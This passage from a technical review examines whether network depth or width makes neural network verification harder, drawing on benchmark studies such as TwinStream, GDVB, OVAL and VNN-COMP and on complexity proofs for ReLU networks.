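By construction, the output is positive for every input, so the property holds with a margin of exactly m at any depth and width. A verifier still has to prove this, and its computed bound can fall below zero because the relaxation replaces the ReLUs in each half separately, which allows s(x) to be lower in one half than in the other.

The 81 networks cover every combination of 5, 10 or 25 inputs; 2, 4 or 5 layers; 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer in each half; and a margin of 0.01, 1 or 10. Their weights are random, so accuracy is not a factor. The time limit was again two hours, and every timeout counts as 7,200 seconds in the mean times below.

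| Verifier (2017) | What it splits | Properties proved, of 81 | Mean time (s) | Effect of more layers | Effect of wider layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP solver | ReLU states | 53 | 2,647 | slower | slower |
| Planet | ReLU states | 51 | 2,879 | slower | slower |
| BaB | input ranges | 23 | 5,248 | faster | slower |

Widening the layers slowed down the MILP solver, Planet and BaB to a similar degree. Adding layers also slowed down the MILP solver and Planet, which both search over the states of the ReLUs. BaB, which halves the range of an input value at each split, did better on deeper networks.

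Bunel and colleagues call this last result surprising and offer no explanation. A likely cause is their use of random weights from Glorot initialisation, a standard scheme that gives the weights of a layer with n neurons a variance of about 1/n. A linear layer with such weights roughly preserves the mean square of its inputs, but a ReLU sets about half the values to 0, which halves the mean square. If the biases are small, typical values shrink by a factor of √2 per layer, so going from two to five layers shrinks s(x) by a factor of about 2.8 while m stays the same.

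The error the relaxation can make in s(x) also shrinks, at least on small input regions, and the property becomes easier to prove. BaB would benefit most, because the margin affected its running time more than that of the MILP solver or Planet. Those two slowed down with depth despite this advantage. The slowdown might be larger on networks whose outputs keep their scale.

Every neuron in a TwinStream network also has an exact twin in the other half, which Bunel and colleagues note may favour methods that reason directly about neuron states. When they ran newer methods on these networks in 2020, a MILP solver again did best and the methods that split input ranges did worst. BaBSR, whose splitting score ignores how fixing a neuron affects the neurons correlated with it, also did poorly.

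The time limit also hides part of the effect of size. A network that needs three hours and one that needs three weeks both count as 7,200 seconds. BaB failed on 58 of the 81 networks and the MILP solver on 28. In early results on PCAMNIST, which Bunel and colleagues give in an appendix, no method solved more than half the problems. Curves with so many runs at the limit can show that larger networks take longer to verify, but they understate how quickly the time grows.

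As with PCAMNIST, the published curves compare networks of different depths but the same width, so the deeper networks also have more neurons. However, the grid contains some networks of equal size. If the layer counts exclude the output layer, two layers of 20 neurons and four layers of 10 both have 40 neurons across both halves, while two layers of 50 and five layers of 20 both have 100. Each pair can be compared at three numbers of inputs and three margins, which gives 18 comparisons with the total number of neurons held fixed. Bunel and colleagues did not make these comparisons, but their research group, oval-group, published code with the paper that includes a script to generate the networks.

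### The same neurons in more layers

To find out which features of a problem can affect a verifier, Xu and colleagues ran a series of small trials that each changed one feature. In the trial on layers, they kept the total number of neurons the same, arranging 256 neurons in one, two or four dense layers. In the trial on neurons, they kept four layers and spread 16, 64 or 256 neurons evenly over them. They trained each network ten times and used the verifier Planet to verify 100 robustness properties on handwritten digits.

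Planet's running time could increase with both the number of neurons and the number of layers. The trial on layers is directly relevant to how much running time each extra neuron adds. Suppose a designer wants to add 192 neurons to a network with one layer of 64. Putting them in the same layer gives one layer of 256, while stacking them gives four layers of 64. If the stacked network takes longer to verify, the added neurons increase running time more as depth than as width.

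The arrangements also differ in their number of weights. The counts below assume 784 pixel inputs and ten outputs.

| Hidden layers × width | Neurons | Weights | Neurons in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 256 | 256 | 203,264 | 256 |
| 2 × 128 | 256 | 118,016 | 128 |
| 4 × 64 | 256 | 63,104 | 64 |

The deepest network has less than a third of the weights of the shallowest, so the number of weights does not explain its longer running time. The last column suggests that the cause is looser bounds. Bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, which contains all 256 neurons of the shallowest network but only 64 of the 256 in the deepest. The bounds of the other 192 can loosen from layer to layer.

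However, Xu and colleagues describe the study as opportunistic. They looked for problems on which a feature made a difference and did not try to rank the features or measure how they interact, so they write only that verification time "can increase" with the number of layers. An effect found this way could be absent on other networks, or different for verifiers whose running time is divided differently from Planet's. For example, the time for linear bound propagation scales as L²n³, so narrower layers are faster when the total number of neurons is fixed.

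Their other trials show how many things besides depth and width a controlled experiment has to keep the same:

| Feature | What changed | Verifier | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | 16, 64 or 256 in four layers | Planet | time increases |
| Layers | 1, 2 or 4 with 256 neurons | Planet | time increases |
| Layer type | dense or convolutional, same number of neurons | ERAN | number of properties settled changes |
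| Activation function | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | ERAN | number settled changes |
| Number of inputs | 1/16, 1/4 or all of the original | BaB | number settled increases with inputs |
| Range of input values | from 1/4 to 4 times the original | ERAN | number settled decreases with range |
| Perturbation radius | 0.01 to 0.1 | Reluplex | time increases |
| Centre of the region | ten images | Neurify | number settled changes |
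| Initial weights | ten training runs of one network | Planet | number settled changes |

The result in the last row is a problem for any study that trains one network per size. The number of properties Planet settled on the same architecture varied with the random initial weights. PCAMNIST has one network for each depth and width, so the difference between two points on its curves could be partly due to chance. The trials on neurons and layers used ten training runs per network, which makes such chance differences less likely.

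The row on the number of inputs conflicts with PCAMNIST, where problems became harder as inputs were added. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, and in PCAMNIST each added input also gives the classifier new information. Still, the conflict is a reason not to generalize from a single set of networks. Results also varied by verifier, as the perturbation radius affected Reluplex's running time but not Neurify's.

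### Changing many features together

Trials that change one feature at a time miss interactions between features. For example, extra layers might slow a verifier down only when the layers are wide. Testing every combination of settings would reveal such interactions, but the number of tests quickly becomes impractical. GDVB, the benchmark generator that Xu and colleagues built, therefore uses a covering array, a much shorter list of combinations in which every pair of levels of any two features appears at least once.

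Their simplest example has three features with two levels each. A full grid has eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all pairs:

| Problem | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of levels. Covering only pairs saves much more when there are more features. GDVB varies seven: the number of neurons, the number of dense layers, the number of convolutional layers, the number of inputs, the range of the inputs, and the radius and centre of the input region. With five or six levels each, the full grid has 112,500 combinations. GDVB excluded impossible combinations, such as a network without layers, and covered all the remaining pairs of levels for a large network with 44 problems.

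This saving makes it harder to isolate the effect of depth, because no two problems in the table differ in only one column. To estimate the effect of the number of neurons, one could compare the average time for A and B with the average for C and D. Each pair has one network with all its convolutional layers and one with half of them, and likewise for dense layers, so the layer counts balance out. But in A and B, the two layer counts are either both full or both halved, whereas in C and D one is full and the other halved. If that combination affects the running time, the estimate for the number of neurons will include its effect.

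GDVB starts from an existing network, removes the required number of layers, and rescales the remaining ones to reach the target number of neurons, so it can vary the number of layers without changing the total number of neurons. It then trains the new network by distillation, in which the network learns to imitate the original's outputs. This keeps accuracy close to the original's, but the weights still change, so Xu and colleagues trained each network five times to account for this.

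GDVB was applied to two networks. One is a digit classifier with four convolutional and three dense layers and about 48,000 neurons. The other, DAVE-2, computes a steering angle from a camera image and has five convolutional and four dense hidden layers, with 82,668 neurons. The table gives the average number of problems each verifier settled in 2020, with a limit of four hours per problem. ERAN appears in four versions that compute bounds in different ways.

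| Verifier | Digit classifier, settled of 30 | DAVE-2, settled of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN (DeepPoly) | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| ERAN (RefinePoly) | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| ERAN (DeepZono) | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| ERAN (RefineZono) | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Xu and colleagues plotted the largest and median level of each feature among the problems each verifier solved, to see which features limited it. Reluplex handled several dense layers but performed poorly with larger numbers of neurons and with convolutional layers. The two refined versions of ERAN, which spend more time on tighter bounds, did worse than the simpler versions on networks with more layers.

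The plot for Reluplex suggests that the number of neurons matters more than depth, while the plots for ERAN show that depth slows the methods that do more work per layer. The conclusion about Reluplex is weakened by the small size of the dense layers that are added or removed in DAVE-2. The network's four dense layers have 1,164, 100, 50 and 10 neurons, together 1.6% of the total, while the first convolutional layer has 67%. Even if adding a few small layers has little effect on Reluplex's verification time, adding large ones might increase it substantially.

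The plots also leave out every problem that a verifier failed to settle. Planet settled an average of 3.4 problems derived from DAVE-2, and a median over so few problems can shift a lot when one is added or removed. GDVB was designed to compare verifiers fairly over a wide range of problems, and it is less suited to isolating the effect of one feature.

Later work has also used GDVB to generate verification problems. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used it to create 60 problems on image classifiers as a hard test for the NeuralSAT solver. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) started from a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons and generated 38 networks that vary in the number of layers, neurons per layer and other features. Both sets of problems were computationally harder than those in other studies.

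The 38 networks are a better starting point for studying depth than DAVE-2, because the network they were derived from has equally wide layers. But the 2024 benchmark's 90 problems cannot be divided evenly among 38 networks, so some networks have more properties than others. A plain average over deep and shallow networks would therefore mix the effect of depth with differences between the properties.

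### Changing the size but not the function

Retraining is the main weakness of all the experiments on trained networks. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) criticises benchmarks made by retraining or distillation because they take a lot of computation to produce and because often nobody knows whether the property holds on the new network. The paper's tool, ReluSplitter, instead modifies the networks in existing benchmarks to make stable neurons unstable.

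A small calculation shows that a network can gain unstable neurons and still compute the same function. Take the second-layer neuron from the earlier example, whose input z = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. It is always on, so its output equals z. Now replace it with two neurons:

- p = max(z − 1.5, 0)
- q = max(1.5 − z, 0)

Since p − q = z − 1.5 for every z, the next layer can recover the old output as 1.5 + p − q. The network is one neuron wider but gives the same output for every input, so its accuracy and margin are unchanged. However, the inputs of p and q both range from −1 to 1, so two unstable neurons have replaced one stable neuron. At z = 1.5, the triangle relaxation allows p = 0 and q = 0.5, so the recovered output can be as low as 1.0 instead of 1.5.

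The search may also become longer. If p is on, q must be off, because their inputs have opposite signs. A verifier that updates its neuron bounds after each split can detect this, but one that keeps its old bounds treats p and q as separate decisions.

A network can also become deeper without becoming harder to search. For example, a new layer of the same width can follow any hidden layer and copy its outputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the ReLUs in the new layer change nothing. The new neurons all have a lower bound of 0, so they are stable and add no splits, although the verifier has more weights to process in each subproblem.

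By these constructions, one extra neuron in an existing layer can add more to the verification time than 1,000 neurons in a new layer. Training is unlikely to produce either arrangement exactly, but they show why the number of layers and neurons alone cannot determine the running time. None of the experiments on depth and width described above reports how many unstable neurons each network had, so it is unclear whether the slower networks needed longer searches or only more time per subproblem.

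Knowing the correct answer in advance also exposes errors in the verifiers. On TwinStream, Reluplex reported counterexamples for 17 networks although none exist. Bunel and colleagues traced this to numerical problems by running the supposed counterexamples through the networks. A verifier that stops early with a wrong answer looks fast, so a timing study that missed such errors would underestimate the time needed for verification.

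*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* applies the same principle to newer verifiers. Its problems are robust by construction, and testing popular verifiers on them revealed several concerns about numerical tolerance and a programming error. The paper also introduces a difficulty profile, a set of quantities that measure different sources of difficulty in a problem. In tests of five current verifiers, some problems put more strain on numerical reliability, others on the quality of the relaxation or on the search. Measuring this profile for networks with the same number of neurons but different depths could show whether a slowdown comes from loose bounds or a poor choice of splits.

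## What do benchmark networks of different depth and width show?

Deeper benchmark networks are not consistently harder to verify. Wide and Deep, two image classifiers often used to test verifiers, have almost the same number of ReLUs. In tests from 2025, four out of five verifiers solved a slightly larger share of the problems on Deep. On digit classifiers, all five did worse with four hidden layers than with two, but the four-layer network also has twice as many neurons. In both cases the researchers chose the perturbation radii separately for each network, based on how hard the problems were, which can hide or even reverse an effect of depth. The newest results at a shared radius compare two networks of different width, so they don't isolate the effect of depth.

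### The competition

Most of these networks have appeared in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner that year was α,β-CROWN, which combines Beta-CROWN with several later methods.

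A benchmark is a set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes the benchmark sets the limits, which may total at most six hours. The 186 problems on aircraft collision avoidance therefore get only 116 seconds each. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with more processor cores and one with a GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

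This scoring system ranks tools and provides little information about networks. A tool gets the same points whether it takes one second or 100, and the final score adds up results from benchmarks with different networks, properties and limits. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that developers see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them. The developers of α,β-CROWN tuned an average of ten parameters per benchmark, according to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. A network can therefore look easy to verify partly because developers tuned a verifier for its benchmark. König and colleagues tested verifiers on 79 networks and found that none was best on every problem, so a difference between two networks may also depend on the verifier.

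To compare shapes, one needs results for each network separately, and these mostly come from papers that reuse the competition's networks.

### Wide and Deep

The OVAL set, named after Bunel and colleagues' research group, contains three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) built 512 robustness problems on them in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The layer counts below exclude the output layer.

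| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Problems | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 convolutional, 1 dense | 3,172 | 173 | 53 |
| Wide | 2 convolutional, 1 dense | 6,244 | 196 | 53 |
| Deep | 4 convolutional, 1 dense | 6,756 | 143 | 40 |

The ReLU counts are consistent with Wide having the same 100-neuron dense layer as Base and convolutional layers twice as large, which would give it 2 · 3,072 + 100 = 6,244 ReLUs. Deep has two more hidden layers than Wide but only 8% more ReLUs. Comparing Deep with Wide therefore comes close to testing depth with the number of neurons held fixed, which most of the controlled experiments do not do.

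Each verifier had 1,000 seconds per problem on a machine with eight processor cores. The baseline is a branch-and-bound verifier that solves linear programs with the triangle relaxation. Oliva, the paper's new method, uses the same relaxation and splitting rule but first searches the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. One version always picks the subproblem that seems most likely to contain one, and the other sometimes picks a less likely subproblem at random, as in simulated annealing.

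| Verifier (2025) | Base: solved, mean time | Wide: solved, mean time | Deep: solved, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 (24%), 771 s | 40 (20%), 734 s | 33 (23%), 695 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 58 (34%), 642 s | 63 (32%), 558 s | 55 (38%), 552 s |
| NeuralSAT | 70 (40%), 621 s | 65 (33%), 533 s | 55 (38%), 540 s |
| Oliva, greedy | 154 (89%), 185 s | 131 (67%), 240 s | 92 (64%), 251 s |
| Oliva, annealing | 159 (92%), 155 s | 112 (57%), 288 s | 87 (61%), 262 s |

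Three of the five verifiers (the baseline, α,β-CROWN and the annealing version of Oliva) were faster on Deep than on Wide. Every verifier except the greedy version of Oliva also solved a larger share of Deep's problems than of Wide's. This suggests that extra layers don't always add more verification time than extra width.

The differences between Wide and Deep in the table are too small to show that either network is harder to verify. The largest is six percentage points, and with 143 and 196 problems, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about five points. The real uncertainty is larger, because there are more than three problems per image and problems on the same image tend to be similar.

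The mean times are even less reliable than the shares. α,β-CROWN left 133 of Wide's 196 problems unsolved. If each of these counted as 1,000 seconds, they alone would bring the mean to 679 seconds, but the reported mean is 558. The averages therefore seem to cover only solved problems. As a result, α,β-CROWN has a longer mean time on Base than on Wide, even though Base is half the size and the verifier solved a slightly larger share of its problems.

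Base looks no easier than the larger networks in the first row but much easier in the last two, probably because many of the properties are false. Proving a property means settling every subproblem, so the order of the search makes no difference, but if the property is false, a good order leads to a counterexample sooner. Oliva differs from the baseline only in the order, so most of the extra problems it solves should have counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva was about as fast as the baseline on true properties and much faster on false ones.

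The greedy version solved 112 more problems than the baseline on Base, 91 more on Wide and 59 more on Deep. So in this set the number of solved problems largely measures how quickly a verifier finds counterexamples. Doubling the size of the network made counterexamples harder to find, and it mattered little whether the extra neurons went into new layers or existing ones. The results are weaker evidence about the time needed for proofs, where loose bounds should slow a verifier most.

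### Older and newer results on the same networks

Results on the OVAL networks differ greatly between years, partly because the tests have changed. In 2021, Beta-CROWN needed an average of 118 seconds per property on Base, with a time limit of one hour. Four years later, α,β-CROWN failed on two thirds of the Base problems in the table above, although verifiers had not become worse. The 2025 test used different problems that the researchers had selected to be hard, a shorter time limit, and a machine without the GPU on which α,β-CROWN normally runs.

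*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) gives a better picture of progress. It tests several versions of α,β-CROWN on the 30 OVAL problems from the competition, using a recent GPU. Its method adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. For example, if the search has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off, then d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1 holds for their 0/1 variables, and the verifier can use this inequality everywhere else in the search.

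| Method | Solved, of 30 | Mean time (s) | Mean subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 20 | 23 | 36,299 |
| With cuts from a MILP solver | 25 | 32 | 13,182 |
| With cuts from settled subproblems | 22 | 19 | 10,589 |
| With automatic choice of cuts | 26 | 60 | 20,938 |

At most 27 of the 30 properties can be true, so the last version is close to the limit. It took longer on average because it also solved harder problems. The averages for subproblems cover only problems that needed branching.

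Zhou and colleagues report these numbers for all three networks together, so the gain from 20 to 26 solved problems could come mainly from Deep, mainly from Wide or from both. Better cuts might well change which of the two is harder to verify. Pooled results like these are common, which is why there is so little recent evidence on shape even though the networks have been in use for years.

### Choosing the radii

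Zhang and colleagues wanted problems that require a real search, so they looked for a suitable radius for every image on every network. Their procedure is a bisection:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 16/255 and take its midpoint, 8/255.
2. Run the baseline at this radius. If it has to split the problem, keep the radius and go on to the next image.
3. If it finds a counterexample without splitting, the radius is too large, so continue with the lower half of the range. If it proves the property without splitting, continue with the upper half.
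4. Repeat with the new midpoint until the budget runs out.

For a typical image, the verifier has to search only within a band of radii. At smaller radii the first relaxation proves the property, and at larger radii the verifier finds a counterexample straight away. In a network with looser bounds, the relaxation fails at a smaller radius, so the band starts lower.

Suppose the band runs from 5/255 to 9/255 on a shallow network and from 2/255 to 7/255 on a deep one. The procedure accepts 8/255 immediately on the shallow network. On the deep network, it finds a counterexample at 8/255, then moves down to 4/255 and accepts it.

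| Radius | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | proved at once | search needed (selected) |
| 6/255 | search needed | search needed |
| 8/255 | search needed (selected) | counterexample at once |

The benchmark now compares the shallow network at a radius of 8/255 with the deep one at 4/255. The deep network may take less time because far fewer neurons are unstable at half the radius. But the shallow network would need no search at 4/255, so the selection has reversed the effect of depth at that radius.

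More often, selecting problems this way will just make the effect smaller. On every network, the selected problems are hard enough to need a split and easy enough that no counterexample turns up immediately. The baseline solved 24%, 20% and 23% of the problems on Base, Wide and Deep. These shares may be similar partly because the radii were chosen using the baseline's own search trees.

Using the same radius for both networks removes this problem, but differences in robustness can still distort the comparison. In the example, the deep network finishes first at 8/255 because it is less robust there. A fair comparison of proof times needs a shared radius, ideally several, at which the property holds on both networks.

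The OVAL results can still be used to rank the five verifiers, since all of them worked on the same problems. They can also show that a network with two extra hidden layers does not always take longer to verify than a wider one. But they cannot show which shape is harder to verify at a given radius, and the sets of images also differ, with 40 images for Deep and 53 for Wide.

Other benchmarks also commonly select problems by difficulty. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses residual networks, leaves out images that plain CROWN can verify and then draws 100 of the remaining ones for each network. If CROWN verifies 95% of the images on one network and 60% on another, the benchmark doesn't show this large difference in difficulty, because both networks end up with 100 images on which CROWN fails. The 60 GDVB problems used to test NeuralSAT similarly exclude problems that α,β-CROWN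 and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds.

### Digit classifiers with two, four and six layers

The competition's fully connected networks for handwritten digits have 256 neurons in every hidden layer and differ only in the number of layers. The parameter counts below are based on 784 inputs and ten outputs.

| Hidden layers × width | ReLUs | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 269,322 |
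| 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 400,906 |
| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 532,490 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the two smaller networks with the same five verifiers and the same limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier (2025) | 2 × 256: solved of 100 | Mean time (s) | 4 × 256: solved of 78 | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96 (96%) | 126 | 65 (83%) | 195 |
| α,β-CROWN | 87 (87%) | 51 | 44 (56%) | 428 |
| NeuralSAT | 99 (99%) | 32 | 54 (69%) | 392 |
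| Oliva, greedy | 95 (95%) | 97 | 67 (86%) | 146 |
| Oliva, annealing | 99 (99%) | 58 | 53 (68%) | 143 |

All five verifiers solved a smaller share of the problems on the deeper network and took longer on those they solved. α,β-CROWN's mean time rose more than eightfold. These differences are much larger than those between Wide and Deep, and for most of the verifiers they are unlikely to be due to chance.

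The same bisection as before set the radii, so they differ between the two networks. If the deeper network has looser bounds, the bisection will tend to give it smaller radii, which should make its problems easier. The deeper network was still harder to verify, which makes the result somewhat stronger evidence than it first appears, although the difference at a shared radius could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

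The comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size, because the four-layer network also has 512 more neurons. A two-layer network with 512 neurons per layer might have been just as slow. Only the experiment by Xu and colleagues, which arranged 256 neurons in one, two or four layers, directly tests the effect of depth.

The size of the slowdown also depends on the verifier. The baseline's mean time rose by about half, while NeuralSAT's rose twelvefold. One possible explanation is that the baseline's relaxation, which uses linear programs, gives tighter bounds than the linear bound propagation in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Tighter bounds should help more in deeper networks, where error grows through more layers. But the baseline was also used to help select the problems, so this is only a guess.

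The available results for the six-layer network are combined with those for the other two networks. In 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* compared six verifiers on 90 of these problems, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The set has 30 properties and three networks, so every property apparently applies to every network. If so, the networks share the same images and radii, and separate counts for each network would be a much better test of added layers than the 2025 one.

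They do contain a useful comparison with CIFAR2020, a set of image classifiers that are more than ten times as large:

| Verifier (2023) | Digit classifiers, 512 to 1,536 neurons: solved of 90 | CIFAR2020, 17,000 to 62,000 neurons: solved of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 78 (87%) | 190 (94%) |
| NeuralSAT | 57 (63%) | 187 (92%) |
| nnenum | 52 (58%) | 68 (33%) |
| MN-BaB | 46 (51%) | 181 (89%) |

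Three of the four verifiers, all but nnenum, did better on the much larger networks. Ranking the two sets' difficulty by number of neurons would therefore have given the wrong order for those three. The sets also differ in radii, training and layer types, so this doesn't show that large networks are easier to verify. The 2021 version of Marabou, an older type of verifier that searches over neuron states with a constraint solver, solved 55 of the digit problems and could not run on the larger networks.

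The 2026 edition of the competition still includes some of these digit problems. One benchmark takes problems from the digit and OVAL sets and uses ReluSplitter to make them harder without changing what the network computes. The altered problems get three times the original time limit, so even within this benchmark, counts of solved problems combine results obtained under different time limits.

### One radius, two widths

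The newest per-network results avoid the selection problem. The proposer of another benchmark in the 2026 competition used certified training on a convolutional network called CNN-7 and on a wider version of it, with the same radius for both. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample.

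| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy (%) | Proved robust (%) | Timed out (%) | Counterexample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 10.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 10.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 20.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 11.04 |
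| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 9.53 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network had 1,433 timeouts, more than twice the narrower network's 658. If every timeout used its full 1,000 seconds, the timeouts took about 400 hours of computing for the wider network and 183 hours for the narrower one. The number of timeouts rose by 70% on TinyImageNet, but it did not rise at 8/255.

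These figures cover the whole test set, including easy images, and neither network's radius was adjusted to suit the verifier. With 10,000 images per network, the gap at 2/255 is too large to be explained by chance differences between images. These results are the best recent evidence here that extra width can slow exact verification but sometimes makes no difference.

The result at 8/255 fits Mao and colleagues' earlier finding that SABR training made interval bounds nearly exact at this radius but not at 2/255. When the bounds are that tight, the verifier can settle most images with little search, and extra width adds few hard problems.

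Training could also explain part of the gap at 2/255. The wider network is more accurate on ordinary images, and the earlier comparison of training methods showed that higher accuracy often comes with looser bounds. If training restricted the wider network's weights less, some of the extra timeouts are due to that rather than to width.

The same rows show how verification time can distort a comparison of robustness. At 2/255, the wider network looks less robust because its proved share is lower, 60.28% against 66.04%. But the verifier found counterexamples on almost the same share of images for both networks. If all the undecided properties were true, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so a faster verifier could change their order.

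### One network for each shape

All these comparisons use only one trained network for each shape, or one for each combination of shape, dataset and radius. The 45 collision avoidance networks in the competition all have the same shape, but verification times in the original study ranged from seconds to days across networks and properties, and some runs never finished. A difference in time between one deep network and one wide network is therefore weak evidence about depth.

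The fully connected digit classifiers used with the ERAN tools would be a good starting point for a stronger test, because they vary in both depth and width. They have 5 or 8 hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons each. The network with eight layers of 100 has 800 hidden neurons, and the one with five layers of 200 has 1,000. If the eight-layer network took longer to verify at the same radii, on properties that hold for both networks, its size could not be the reason. Repeating the test with several training runs per shape would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between networks of the same shape.

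## Does complexity theory rank depth above width?

Complexity theory ranks depth above width only when the number of inputs is fixed. Then the worst-case time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows polynomially with its width, while adding layers of only four neurons makes the problem NP-complete. If the number of inputs can also grow, verification is NP-complete even for a network with a single wide layer. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so these results leave open whether depth increases their verification time more than width does.

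A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the instance's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In verification, the proposed solution is a counterexample. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

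The usual way to prove a problem NP-complete is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. The proofs below start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

### One wide layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that one hidden layer is enough for NP-completeness. They turn a formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. The version below is adapted to the definitions used so far.

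Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network's output is a sum of penalties:

- Each variable adds min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), which is 0 only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. ReLUs can compute this, because it equals xᵢ − max(2xᵢ − 1, 0) for inputs between 0 and 1.
- Each clause adds max(1 − s, 0), where s is the sum of its members. A variable counts as xᵢ and a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. If all inputs are 0 or 1, this penalty is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.

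For the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), with two members per clause to keep it short, the output is

min(x₁, 1 − x₁) + min(x₂, 1 − x₂) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The input (1, 1) satisfies the formula and gives 0. The input (1, 0) violates the second clause and gives 1. The input (0.5, 0.5) avoids both clause penalties, but the variable penalties add up to 1.

If the formula has no solution, fractional inputs cannot make the output 0. When every input is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, some clause is false, so rounding moved each of its members down to 0, by a total of s. At the original input, this clause adds at least 1 − s and its variables add s, so the output is at least 1. A verifier that can decide whether the output is always positive can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

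For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs n inputs and 2n + m hidden neurons. The depth stays at one, but the width and the number of inputs grow with the formula.

### Few inputs make a wide layer easier

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time when only the number of neurons grows.

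The proof counts regions of the input space. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off where w·x + b = 0, which is a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more. These hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. Inside each region no neuron switches, so the network is linear there and a verifier can check the property by solving one linear program per output constraint.

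With two inputs, the N-th line crosses the earlier ones at up to N − 1 points. These points divide it into N pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Starting from a single region, N lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + N) regions. For n inputs, the limit is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. With two inputs and 100 neurons, this gives 5,051 regions, although 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations of states.

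Listing the regions also takes polynomial time. The worst-case running time grows as N^(n+2), multiplied by the time needed to solve a linear program with about N constraints. Doubling the width multiplies N^(n+2) by 16 for two inputs and by 4,096 for ten.

This does not conflict with the result for 3-SAT, which needs one input per variable. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula for the number of regions gives 2^N, so it rules out no combination. For example, the digit classifier in the experiment by Xu and colleagues has 784 inputs and one layer of 256 neurons.

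The same counting argument shows how depth differs from width. Ferlez and Shoukry state their theorem for one hidden layer and for one special architecture, but the argument extends to ordinary deeper networks. Within each region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of x, so each second-layer neuron can cut the region with at most one hyperplane. If one layer makes at most r regions, L layers of the same width make at most r^L. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this bound grows polynomially with width, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. With two inputs, ten layers of 10 neurons make at most 56¹⁰ (about 3 · 10¹⁷) regions, compared with at most 5,051 for one layer of 100 neurons.

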